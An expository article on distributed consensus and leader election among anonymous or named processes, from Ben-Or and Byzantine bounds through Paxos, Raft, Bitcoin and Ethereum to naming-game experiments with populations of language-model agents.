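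Aguilera and Toueg prove that trying to speed this up with a single coin whose result all the processes share can prevent a decision altogether, against a strong adversary, if *f* is at least *n*/3. With three processes, the adversary gives two of them opposite preferences and holds the third back in the previous round. One of the two then tosses the shared coin, and the adversary chooses the third process's messages so that it enters the round with the opposite preference to the result. This leaves two processes with opposite preferences for the next round and a third that the adversary can again steer either way. For inputs 0, 1 and 1, the adversary needs only the first toss to come up 0, so with probability at least 1/2 the processes never decide. With separate coins, the adversary cannot learn in advance what a delayed process will toss.

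### Why the algorithm does not need names

Processes in Ben-Or's algorithm count messages and do not need to know who sent them. A process that crashes may send too few messages but never too many, so *n* − *f* reports from one round always come from *n* − *f* different processes. Anonymous processes can therefore run the algorithm unchanged, provided that they know *n* and *f* and receive identical messages separately. If three equal reports looked like one, as in the model of nameless broadcasters described at the beginning, a process could not tell how many processes had reported.

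Ben-Or's processes also toss coins until enough of the results happen to match, rather than until exactly one processor stands out, as in Itai and Rodeh's election algorithm. Ben-Or pointed out that earlier problems that only randomised algorithms could solve with certainty had all required the processes to be symmetric, whereas deterministic processes cannot solve asynchronous consensus even if they are all different.

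As written, the algorithm never stops, and processes keep exchanging messages after they have decided. Aguilera and Toueg note a simple remedy, in which a process that is about to decide first sends its decision to everyone and then halts. Any process that receives such a message forwards it, decides the same value and halts.

### Shared memory

Processes can also communicate through memory cells that all of them can read and write. Attiya, Gorbach and Moran (2003), in *Computing in totally anonymous asynchronous shared memory systems*, studied anonymous processes that communicate this way and never fail. These processes can reach consensus but cannot elect a leader.

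Election fails because, as Guerraoui and Ruppert note, the processes may run in lockstep and perform the same operations on the same cells.

Consensus is possible because 0 and 1 are different from each other even when the processes are not. Two processes can use three cells, all empty at first. One cell records that somebody has a 0, another that somebody has a 1, and the last holds the result. Each process begins by marking the cell for its own input, and then continues according to that input:

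- A process with input 1 looks at the cell for 0. It decides 1 if the cell is empty and 0 if it is marked, and writes its decision in the result cell.
- A process with input 0 looks at the cell for 1. If the cell is empty, it decides 0. Otherwise it waits until a result appears and decides that.

If the inputs differ, the process with input 1 makes the decision. Its input gives it this role, so the processes do not need to elect a leader. If both inputs are 1, both processes take the role and decide 1.

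In a larger group, some processes with a 1 may find the cell for 0 empty while others find it marked. If the processes know *n*, they can go through *n* − 1 stages, each with fresh cells. In every stage, a process with a 1 drops out if it finds a 0, and reports whether it dropped out or stayed in. A process with a 0 that finds a 1 waits for such a report, and drops out if it reads that a process with a 1 stayed in. A stage in which both values are present removes at least one process but never all. Those left after the last stage all have the same value, which they write down for the others.

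These programs work only if no process crashes. If the process with the 1 stops after marking its cell but before writing the result, the other waits forever. The interval between those two steps is the window of vulnerability that Fischer and colleagues described.

EPFL's lecture slides *Computing with anonymous processes* describe an algorithm for processes that may crash, in which they race along two columns of cells, one for each value. A process that prefers 1 looks at the 0 cell in its current row. If that cell is marked, the process switches its preference to 0. If the cell is empty, the process marks the 1 cell in that row, and decides 1 if the 0 cell in the previous row is also empty. It then moves to the next row. Processes that prefer 0 do the same with the columns exchanged. A process running alone decides in the second row. Two processes can never decide differently, but if they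 have opposite preferences and run in lockstep, they mark both cells in every row and never decide. Another version again favours a value rather than a process, by making processes that prefer 1 pause for longer and longer between rows so that those that prefer 0 can get ahead.

Raynal and Taubenfeld (2019) also remove the shared names of the memory cells, so one process's first cell may be another's third, and show that some coordination problems remain solvable.

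### The one-third bound

A Byzantine process, such as a hacked server or a language model instructed to mislead the others, can send different lies to different recipients. If *t* processes may be Byzantine, consensus requires *n* to be greater than 3*t*, even if all processes have names and work in common rounds. The bound assumes that a liar can misreport what others have told it, which digital signatures make harder by letting a recipient check who wrote a forwarded message.

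To see why three processes cannot reach agreement if one of them may lie, suppose that some algorithm works and that the processes run its programs A, B and C. Connect two copies of each program in a ring of six, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. Give the first three the input 0 and the last three the input 1. This ring is a covering of the triangle for which the algorithm was designed, so each process has one neighbour running each of the other two programs, as it would in the triangle.

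The neighbouring B and C with input 0 cannot tell that they are in a ring of six, because they receive what they would receive in a triangle where A lies, acting towards B as if its input were 0 and towards C as if it were 1. They must therefore decide 0. Similarly, the A and B with input 1 must decide 1, because C could be the liar. But the C with input 0 and the A with input 1 are also neighbours, and to them B could be the liar, so they must agree. This is a contradiction, because that C has decided 0 and that A has decided 1. For larger groups with *n* ≤ 3*t*, the same argument works with three sets of at most *t* processes in place of A, B and C.

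Ben-Or adapted the coin-tossing algorithm to tolerate lying processes when *n* is greater than 5*t*. With six processes and one liar, each process waits for messages from five senders. It proposes a value if at least four reports match, adopts a value if it receives two matching proposals, and decides on that value if it receives four. Ben-Or did not know whether 5*t* was the best bound. In 1984, Bracha published an asynchronous protocol that tolerates up to (*n* − 1)/3 faulty processes.

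Ben-Or's version for lying processes requires each process to identify the sender of every message. The version for crashes only counts messages. Counting is not enough when processes can lie, because one process could send five reports and the others could not tell that they all came from it.

### Several processes with one name

Some systems fall between unique names and full anonymity because some processes share a name. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues (2013), in *Byzantine agreement with homonyms*, call processes with the same identifier homonyms. For instance, people who want some privacy might identify themselves only by their employer's domain name. A recipient can tell which identifier a message came from, but not which of the processes sharing it sent the message. The model assumes that lying processes cannot change their identifiers, which is not true in an open network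 where anyone can create new ones.

Let ℓ be the number of different identifiers. In a partially synchronous system, the processes work in rounds but the network may lose any finite number of messages, which is equivalent to having delays that are bounded only from some unknown time on. Deterministic processes can reach agreement exactly when *n* is greater than 3*t* and the following condition holds:

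| What liars can send and others can count | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Liars can send several messages to one recipient per round | ℓ > 3*t* | ℓ > (*n* + 3*t*)/2 |
| Liars can send one, but recipients cannot count identical messages | ℓ > 3*t* | ℓ > (*n* + 3*t*)/2 |
| Liars can send one, and recipients can count identical messages | ℓ > *t* | ℓ > *t* |

If one of 100 processes may lie, with no limit on its messages, four identifiers are enough in a synchronous system, but a partially synchronous system needs 52.

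In the synchronous algorithm, all processes with the same identifier act as one process. At the start of each simulated round, they send one another their states and all adopt the same one by a fixed rule, such as taking the smallest, so they don't need to choose a representative. A liar can corrupt its whole group, but at most *t* of the ℓ groups contain a liar, so the groups can run any standard agreement algorithm that tolerates *t* liars among ℓ named processes. Honest processes that share an identifier with a liar learn the decision from the other groups at the end.

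With only three identifiers, no algorithm can guarantee agreement if even one process lies, however large *n* is. The liar can send all the messages that a group sharing its identifier would send, so the ring-of-six argument still applies.

The partially synchronous condition depends on *n*, which has an odd consequence. With one liar and four identifiers, four processes can reach agreement but five cannot, even though the fifth is honest. Suppose that the liar has identifier 1, and that the honest processes have the following identifiers and inputs:

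- identifiers 2 and 4, both with input 0;
- identifiers 3 and 4, both with input 1.

The network loses all messages between these two pairs for a long time. The liar sends the first pair the messages that two honest processes with identifier 1 and input 0 would send. To the first pair, this looks like a system of five in which every honest process has input 0 and the process with identifier 3 is a liar that stays silent, so the pair must eventually decide 0. The liar deceives the other pair in the same way, and that pair decides 1.

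The condition ℓ > (*n* + 3*t*)/2 guarantees that at least 3*t* + 1 identifiers each belong to only one process. Five processes with four identifiers have only three such identifiers. The algorithm needs enough processes with unique identifiers because two honest homonyms with different inputs can look like a single liar contradicting itself.

### Why one liar defeats anonymous processes

Anonymous processes are the case ℓ = 1, so every condition in the table rules out agreement if even one process lies. This holds even when the processes work in common rounds, can count identical messages, and each receive at most one message per round from the liar.

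Suppose there are nine honest processes and one liar. Compare two situations that differ only in the state of one honest process, P, which is X in the first and Y in the second. In each situation, the liar acts as an honest process would in whichever of these two states P is not in. The other eight honest processes therefore receive the same messages in both situations and must decide the same value in both. If the processes had names, the eight could distinguish the situations, because P and the liar would have swapped messages.

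The rest of the proof has the same form as Fischer and colleagues' proof. If all honest inputs are 0, the decision must be 0, and if all are 1, it must be 1. Changing the inputs one at a time therefore leads to a starting state from which the liar can still bring about either outcome. In each round, the liar can also change its messages to one recipient at a time, which changes the state of one honest process at a time. By the same reasoning, some choice of messages leaves the outcome open for another round. The liar can keep the outcome open forever this way, without relying on slow messages.

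Agreement becomes possible again if each process can tell its own links apart. Okun and Barak, in *Efficient algorithms for anonymous byzantine agreement*, consider processors without identifiers that are all linked to one another and can detect the link on which a message arrives. Their algorithm works whenever *n* is greater than 3*t*, the same bound as for named processes, and takes

3⌊(*n* − *t*)*t*/(*n* − 2*t*)⌋ + 4

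rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is seven rounds for four processors with one liar, and 19 for ten processors with three.

Port numbers stop a liar from posing as several processes or trading places with an honest one, since all its messages to a given recipient arrive on the same link. They are still weaker than names, because a process that catches a liar on its link 3 cannot use that number to warn the others, whose link 3 leads to a different process.

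### Elections among named servers

Processes in practical systems usually have names, and the algorithms use them. Paxos, which Leslie Lamport devised around 1990, and Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, keep identical copies of data on a small number of servers, often three or five. The servers may crash but do not lie, and each has the list of members.

In Paxos, a server trying to become leader picks a number higher than any it has seen. The number includes the server's name, so no two servers can pick the same one. The server then asks the others to promise to ignore lower numbers. Once a majority has promised, it proposes a value. If any servers in that majority have already accepted a value, the new leader must propose the accepted value with the highest number. The choice is final when a majority accepts it. Any two majorities overlap, so a later leader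 always learns of an earlier choice.

Two servers can still block each other by taking turns to pick higher numbers before either gets a value accepted. Fischer and colleagues proved that endless runs of this kind are unavoidable. Paxos systems therefore try to elect a single leader at a time. A mistake in the election causes delay but never disagreement, so safety does not depend on having exactly one leader. Liveness does require one leader to stay in charge for long enough.

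Raft makes the election an explicit step. The leader regularly sends short messages to show that it is still running. Every other server waits for a random time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and becomes a candidate if no message arrives. The candidate starts a new numbered term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. A server votes at most once per term, and only for a candidate whose data are at least as up to date as its own. A candidate with votes from a majority of all servers becomes leader.

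Suppose the leader of a five-server Raft cluster crashes and two other servers become candidates at almost the same moment. Each votes for itself and gets one more vote, one short of the three it needs. They then draw new random waiting times, say 160 and 290 milliseconds. The server with the shorter wait asks for votes in a new term long before the other would, and it wins. This works if messages usually take much less time than the servers wait, so Raft relies on timing as well as chance.

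The servers could have used their names to break such ties. Ongaro and Ousterhout first planned to rank the servers and let the highest-ranked candidate win, but this caused trouble when a high-ranked server failed during an election. They found random waiting times simpler. In their tests without randomness, repeated ties made elections take more than ten seconds. Adding five milliseconds of random variation reduced the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds.

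## Bitcoin, a network anyone may join

Bitcoin, the payment network that the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008, has no list of members like the one a server in a Raft cluster uses to tell when a majority has voted. Anyone can join or leave at any time, under any number of names, and nobody knows how many participants there are. They still have to agree on the order of all payments, because otherwise an owner could spend the same coin twice. They do this by electing a leader about every ten minutes to add the next batch of payments to a shared record.

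### When one participant can be many

Votes mean little in such a network because one participant can forge many identities, which *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) calls a Sybil attack. Without an authority that certifies identities, two participants can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute.

Douceur proves that such tests have narrow limits. A participant with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest one can pass as 50 participants. If the tests happen at different times, one ordinary computer can pass as any number of participants by taking the tests one after another. Vouching does not help either, because if a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, *q* dishonest participants can admit as many invented ones as they like. Douceur concludes that no large network could meet the conditions for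 keeping false identities out.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) prove in *Permissionless Consensus* that agreement is impossible if nothing limits what a liar can do with extra names. Suppose 99 honest participants all have input 0, and one liar invents 99 more names and runs the honest program for each with input 1. The honest participants must decide 0. If the honest participants all had input 1 and the liar ran the names with input 0, they would have to decide 1. In both cases everyone sees the same 198 names, all apparently honest. Now suppose one of the names with input 0 and 98 of those with input 1 belong to honest participants, and the liar runs the rest. The honest participants cannot tell this case from the other two, so the one with input 0 decides 0 and the others decide 1. The homonym model avoids this problem by assuming that liars cannot create identifiers.

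### A lottery for computing power

Bitcoin's participants do not try to find out who is distinct. They make influence depend on computing power, which nobody can increase by using more names. The method, called proof of work, relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a number that nobody can predict without doing the computation. The participants who compete to lead are called miners, and each follows these steps:

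1. Collect new payments into a block, and add the hash of the previous block.
2. Add an arbitrary number, called a nonce, and compute the hash of the whole block, which lies between 0 and 2^256.
3. If the hash is below a threshold *d*, send the block to everyone. Otherwise change the nonce and try again.
4. When a valid block arrives from someone else, start on the block that follows it.

Each hash wins the election with probability *d*/2^256. A miner that computes a tenth of all the hashes has a one in ten chance of becoming the next leader, whether it uses one name or a thousand. Finding a winning hash takes 2^256/*d* hashes on average, but other miners can check it by computing just one.

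Each block pays newly created coins to its miner, using a key that the miner generated at random. These keys break the symmetry between miners, who would otherwise try the same candidate blocks in the same order if they ran the same program on the same payments. The new coins also give people a reason to take part.

Itai and Rodeh's processors also became candidates at random, but they could choose the right probability only if they knew how many were competing. Miners instead adjust the threshold every 2,016 blocks according to how fast blocks have been appearing. If the total computing power doubles, blocks arrive every five minutes until the next adjustment halves the threshold and restores the ten-minute average.

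Two miners sometimes win at almost the same time. If a block takes ten seconds to reach everyone, the chance that somebody finds a rival block in that time is at most about 1.7%. When there is a rival block, each miner works on the one that arrived first and keeps the other in reserve. The next block extends one of the two branches, and everyone switches to that branch because miners follow the valid chain with the most work. Bitcoin can therefore have two leaders for a while, which an election on a ring must never allow.

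Every ticket in the lottery uses electricity, including the losing ones. In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto compares miners to people who spend resources to dig up gold. Making tickets cheaper would also make it cheaper to buy a majority.

### Catching up from six blocks behind

A leader's block is never final, because a longer chain can always replace it. Suppose a buyer pays a shop and secretly starts mining a different chain in which the same coins go back to the buyer. The shop waits until six blocks confirm its payment before it hands over the goods. If the secret chain later overtakes the public one, the shop loses the payment.

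Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power and *p* = 1 − *q* the honest share. Let *r* be the probability that the attacker ever makes up one block. The attacker finds the next block with probability *q*. Otherwise it falls one further behind and has to make up two, so

*r* = *q* + *p* *r*².

The solutions are 1 and *q*/*p*, and the second applies when *q* is smaller than *p*. To make up *n* blocks, the attacker has to make up one block *n* times, which has probability (*q*/*p*)^*n*. For an attacker with 10% of the power, the probability is (1/9)^*n*, or about 1 in 531,000 for six blocks.

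But the attacker has also been mining while the shop waited. Nakamoto assumes that the honest miners take exactly the average time for their six blocks. The attacker's blocks in that time then follow a Poisson distribution with mean 6*q*/*p* = 2/3. The overall risk is the sum over all the numbers of blocks the attacker may have found:

| Attacker's blocks so far | Probability | Chance of catching up | Product |
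|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5134 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000010 |
| 1 | 0.3423 | 0.0000169 | 0.0000058 |
| 2 | 0.1141 | 0.0001524 | 0.0000174 |
| 3 | 0.0254 | 0.0013717 | 0.0000348 |
| 4 | 0.0042 | 0.0123457 | 0.0000522 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.1111111 | 0.0000626 |
| 6 or more | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0000691 |

The total is about 0.00024, or 1 in 4,100. More than half of it comes from the rare cases in which the attacker finds at least five blocks early on.

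Those are the cases that Nakamoto's assumption underestimates. If the honest miners happen to be slow, the attacker has more time. According to Georgiadis and Zeilberger (2018), in *A Combinatorial-Probabilistic Analysis of Bitcoin Attacks*, Meni Rosenfeld first corrected the formula. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, then supplied proofs. They treat every new block as a separate draw, so the probability that the attacker has *k* blocks when the honest miners find their sixth is

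C(*k* + 5, *k*) × *p*⁶ × *q*^*k*.

For *k* = 5, this is 0.0013, more than twice Nakamoto's figure. The total risk rises to 0.00059, or about 1 in 1,700. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the shop needs six confirmations instead of five against an attacker with 10% of the power, and 539 instead of 340 against one with 45%.

Both calculations ignore network delays and assume that the attacker starts without a lead. Doger and Ulukus (2022), in *Refined Bitcoin Security-Latency Under Network Delay*, let the attacker build up a lead beforehand and delay honest blocks by up to ten seconds. For the best possible attack with 10% of the mining power, they put the risk after six confirmations between 0.112% and 0.177%, several times Nakamoto's estimate. The best earlier bounds were about 0.11% and 0.35%.

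Delays also lower the share of the power that an attacker needs. *Security, Latency, and Throughput of Proof-of-Work Nakamoto Consensus* (2023) gives the exact condition. Let *a* and *h* be the numbers of blocks that the attacker and the honest miners find per second, and Δ the longest delay. If

1/*a* > Δ + 1/*h*,

every block becomes as safe as anyone wants after enough confirmations. If 1/*a* is smaller than the right-hand side, no block is ever safe, however long the shop waits. With ten-minute blocks and ten-second delays, the limit is about 49.8% of the computing power. If blocks appeared every ten seconds, it would be only about 38%, because honest miners would waste much of their work on rival blocks.

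### What an honest majority guarantees

Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2024), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, go beyond the risk to one payment and prove what the whole chain guarantees. Their main model has a fixed number of miners, though the miners don't know it. The miners act in synchronized rounds and can each compute the same number of hashes per round. They cannot tell who sent a message. One adversary controls fewer than half of them, and messages travel much faster than miners find blocks. Under these assumptions, three properties hold with high probability:

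- Common prefix: if honest miners leave out the last *k* blocks of their chains, the remaining chains agree. The chance of an exception falls exponentially as *k* grows.
- Chain growth: every honest miner's chain keeps getting longer at some minimum rate.
- Chain quality: if the adversary controls *t* of *n* miners, its share of the blocks in the chain is at most about *t*/(*n* − *t*).

The last bound is higher than the adversary's share of the power because the adversary can hold back a block until an honest miner finds a rival, then publish its own and get it to the other miners first. If the adversary has 40% of the power and 100 blocks are mined, its 40 blocks can displace 40 of the 60 honest ones. The chain then keeps 60 blocks, two thirds of which are the adversary's.

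Common prefix and chain quality are enough for a payment record, because an honest leader eventually includes every valid payment, which then stays in place. They do not automatically give consensus on a single value. If every miner writes its input into its blocks and the majority of the blocks decides, an adversary with more than a third of the computing power could supply most of the blocks and violate validity. Garay and colleagues raise the limit to one half by making each input a separate entry with its own proof of work and having miners count entries instead of blocks. Each hash is an attempt at both a block and an entry, so the adversary cannot move its power from one to the other.

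Garay and colleagues assume an honest majority in their proofs. Nakamoto had argued that an attacker with most of the computing power would earn more by following the rules, but they do not prove that miners have a reason to be honest.

### What an open network cannot do

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden ask how much of this uncertainty is unavoidable. They distinguish settings by what participants know about who is taking part, and collect the largest share of the resources, such as computing power or coins, that liars can hold without preventing agreement:

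| Who is taking part | Example | Delays with a known limit | Delays bounded only from an unknown time on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Bitcoin | Below 1/2 | Impossible |
| Some of the names on a known list | Ouroboros | Below 1/2 | Impossible |
| All honest names on a known list | Algorand | Below 1/2 | Below 1/3 |

The list can change as the system runs. In the first row, agreement is possible only with high probability. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every deterministic protocol in that setting has a run in which honest participants never finish, even if the liars hold a tiny share of the resources and only delay their own messages or crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson needed unlimited message delays to prove a similar result, but here not knowing who is present has the same effect.

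The two cases are impossible even if no participant lies. If messages between two groups of participants are slow, each group must allow for the possibility that the other has left and decide without it, so the two can decide differently. The same argument rules out consensus when half the processes may crash. In Bitcoin, each group would keep extending its own chain, and when contact returned, everyone would discard the chain with less work, including payments that had many confirmations. With a fixed list of members, servers on the smaller side would stop, giving up liveness to preserve safety.

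Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also prove that in the first two settings, no protocol can keep an agreed record that confirms payments as fast as messages actually travel. The waiting time must depend on the longest delay the designers allow for, even when the network is fast and everyone is honest.

### Stake instead of work

Proof of stake replaces computing power with coins. Participants called validators lock up some of the network's own coins as a deposit, and a random draw chooses leaders with probability proportional to their deposits. Someone who splits 320 coins among ten names has the same total chance of being chosen as someone who keeps them under one. The draw uses almost no electricity. Proof of stake also gives participants a public list of names whose deposits they can count, which puts the network lower in the table.

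A network in which some validators may be offline still belongs in the second row. Ouroboros, which the Cardano network uses, elects leaders by stake but otherwise follows a longest-chain rule like Bitcoin's. IOG, the company that develops Cardano, says that a majority of the active stake must be honest, and that the network recovered from a recent incident without outside intervention.

If all honest validators stay online, they can vote on each block, with votes weighted by stake. Agreement can then be final rather than probabilistic, as long as dishonest validators hold less than a third of the stake, the usual Byzantine bound.

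Deposits also make it possible to fine attackers. But *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) proves that if validators may be offline, no protocol can always make an attack costly for the attackers while sparing honest validators, because any group large enough to break agreement can also avoid being singled out.

Proof-of-stake protocols have another weakness because their blocks take little computation to produce. An attacker can buy old keys from people who have since sold their coins, and use them to sign a different history from that time on. In Bitcoin, the attacker would have to redo all the work. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every proof-of-stake protocol is vulnerable to this long-range attack if it relies only on cryptography that is quick to compute and whose results do not depend on the time, such as ordinary signatures. Possible defences include keys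 that expire and computations that take a fixed time.

### Hiding the winner

A Bitcoin miner reveals that it has won only when it publishes its block, so nobody can attack the winner beforehand. In Ethereum, which switched from proof of work to proof of stake in 2022, validators combine their contributions into a public random number that selects the leaders for the next 32 time slots, so everybody can see who they are. *Secret leader election*, a page on Ethereum's website, explains that an attacker could find the internet address of a chosen validator and flood it with traffic so that it misses its slot. The leader of the next slot would profit, because it could collect the fees from both slots.

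Secret leader election hides the winner from everyone else until it acts. In the leading design, Whisk, each validator has a secret number *k* and a public tracker, the pair (*rG*, *krG*), where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *r* is random. Anyone can disguise a tracker by multiplying both parts by a new random number. The owner still recognises it, because the second part is always *k* times the first, but nobody else can find *k*. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7441* sets out the election:

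1. Public random numbers select 16,384 trackers as candidates.
2. For 8,192 slots, or about a day, each leader takes a small group of these trackers, disguises them and changes their order. It also publishes a proof that it has done nothing else, which does not reveal the new order.
3. Public random numbers pick 8,192 of the shuffled trackers and assign one to each future slot.
4. The owner of a tracker waits for its slot, then publishes a block with a proof that it knows *k*.

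Validators need names so that others can count their stake, and the shuffle makes the candidates anonymous again without producing a second winner. This protects a leader less than the number of candidates suggests, because one computer can run many validators. If a fifth of the computers run four fifths of the validators, each leader is hidden among about 2,100 computers.

A simpler proposal allows several winners. Each of *N* validators draws a private number and may lead if the number falls below a threshold, which happens with probability 5/*N*. At least one validator qualifies in 99.3% of slots, but more than one qualifies in about 96%. The validator with the lowest number could then lead, but EIP-7441 rejects this proposal because rival blocks would make it harder to choose between chains. Whisk is designed to elect a single leader, but this may also be vulnerable to attack. Dou, Ni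 and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on this type of election in which a dishonest leader publishes several valid versions of the network's state, so that later elections may no longer have a unique winner.

Ethereum had not adopted either design by late 2026. In July, its website still placed both in the research phase, and the *EIP-7441* specification is a work in progress based on an old version of the network's software. Meanwhile, leaders have become easier to predict because of *EIP-7917*, a change by Oshitani and Drake (2025) that fixes the schedule of leaders through the end of the next 32 slots. It was part of the Fusaka upgrade, which went live on December 3, 2025, according to the *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective*. Services that promise users early confirmation need to know who will lead. Oshitani and Drake note that the schedule could later hold encrypted names, but they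 expect other planned changes to reduce the need for secrecy.

The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, is due on a test network on December 15, 2026, but has no date yet for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's *strawmap*, a draft plan up to 2029, lists two main changes for Glamsterdam, and secret leader election is not one of them. A later step in the plan would replace today's signing keys with ones that quantum computers cannot break. The research post *RANDAO Breaks at L* points out that this would disable another proposed method of secret election, which depends on the present keys, and offers a quantum-resistant replacement.

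## Language models that settle on a choice without discussion

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it is given, called the prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM prompted to act as one member of a group. Copies of one model with the same prompt are close to anonymous agents, because they run the same program from the same starting state. They can also make random choices, since a model usually draws each word at random from the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word. Nobody has given these agents a rule for reaching agreement, so researchers have to test whether they reach it.

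### The naming game

In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents meet, and each names an option without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if their choices match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its own last few meetings, and there is no reward for group-wide agreement.

Physicists study a simpler version in which each agent keeps a list of names, empty at first. In each meeting, one agent says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other agent also has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the other agent adds it. Suppose agent 1 knows only A and agent 2 only B. Agent 1 says A, so agent 2 now knows both names. If agent 2 then says A to agent 1, both keep only A. A name that more agents have produces more matches, and each match deletes other names, so the group ends up with a single name. According to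 *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), this takes time of order *N*^(3/2) for *N* agents if any two can meet. The game breaks the symmetry between names, much as a flock breaks the symmetry between directions, and leaves the agents interchangeable.

Centola and Baronchelli showed in 2015 that people playing the game also settle on one name with nobody in charge. Passaro, Flint and colleagues add in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) that they did so when any player could meet any other, but not when the players formed a chain or a random network with four neighbours each.

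### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of one model play the game. At every meeting, each agent chose from ten letters listed in a new random order. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt contained the agent's last five meetings and its score. It described a game between two players, without mentioning a larger group, and the agent had to pick a letter for Player 1.

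The groups agreed on a single letter with all four models tested. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so by about round 15, and groups using the older Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later papers, a round is *N* meetings. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

At first the agents differ only through their random choices and the partners they meet. Once they agree, their memories fill with the same letter, so they become nearly identical again. They have no information that a group exists, so they cannot detect that it has agreed. For other anonymous agents, this is called stabilising without terminating.

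### A preference that no single agent has

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that some names won far more often than others, which should not happen if all names are equally attractive. This occurred even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. They traced the cause in a game with only two names, Q and M.

In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 5,079 times, which is within the range of chance. After a match, an agent repeated its name 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. If agents always behaved this way, two that mismatched would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change. Agreement therefore depends on the exceptions, and these favour M. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the names reversed, an agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. By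 the third meeting, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and all 40 groups eventually settled on it.

Llama 3 groups also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups did so in 36. The result is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended this to eleven pairs of words and much larger groups. They recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and then simulated the agents from these tables, which takes far less computation than running the model at every meeting. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a single agent's preference, or create one where there was none. For the pair "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on "his",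 although single agents of all four had nearly the same initial tendencies.

Results are more predictable in larger groups, because a few chance early matches can decide the winner in a small group but average out in a large one. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, and in 98% and then 100% at larger sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two of the pairs, large Llama groups never settled on either word.

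*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether such a result is still a norm, since the group could not have settled on anything else. Above the threshold, the names are no longer equal alternatives because the model's probabilities have already determined the winner, much as the rule "take the largest input" does for other agents.

### When each agent can see all the others

Group size has the opposite effect in an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Here, agents start with one of two arbitrary opinions. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again. If *m* is the lead of the first opinion as a share of the group, the probability of choosing it is roughly

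*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group hold the first opinion, so that *m* = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses it about 60% of the time, and the lead does not grow. With β = 2, it does so 69% of the time, and the lead grows.

A growing lead is not enough for full agreement, because even in a unanimous group an agent switches to the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). To keep the expected number of dissenters among *N* agents below one, β must exceed about ½ ln *N*, or 2.0 for 50 agents. For most models β also falls as the list of opinions gets longer, so each model has a largest group that can agree in a reasonable time.

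De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test. All these models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. In the naming game, an agent never has to read more than five past meetings, however large the group is.

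### Agents that refuse to change

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few committed agents, which always use the same name, could overturn an established choice. In the averaging model, a single agent that never moves eventually pulls all the others to its value. Here the committed agents usually had to reach a critical number, and below it the group remained mixed. The numbers for the Q and M game were:

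| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. In theoretical models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's choice is between 10% and 40%, and experiments with people found it to be about 25%.

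The position of the committed agents matters if some agents can't meet each other. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using the same tables of choice probabilities. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median critical share was 3% if the committed agents had the most links, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links. Sparse networks also slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve and, for two pairs of words, changed which word usually won.

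### Do the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models' training data may have described such experiments, and that the models may be reproducing the known result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the game would end in agreement. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation narrows an agent's options to the last name that matched, which would make further matches on that name trivial.

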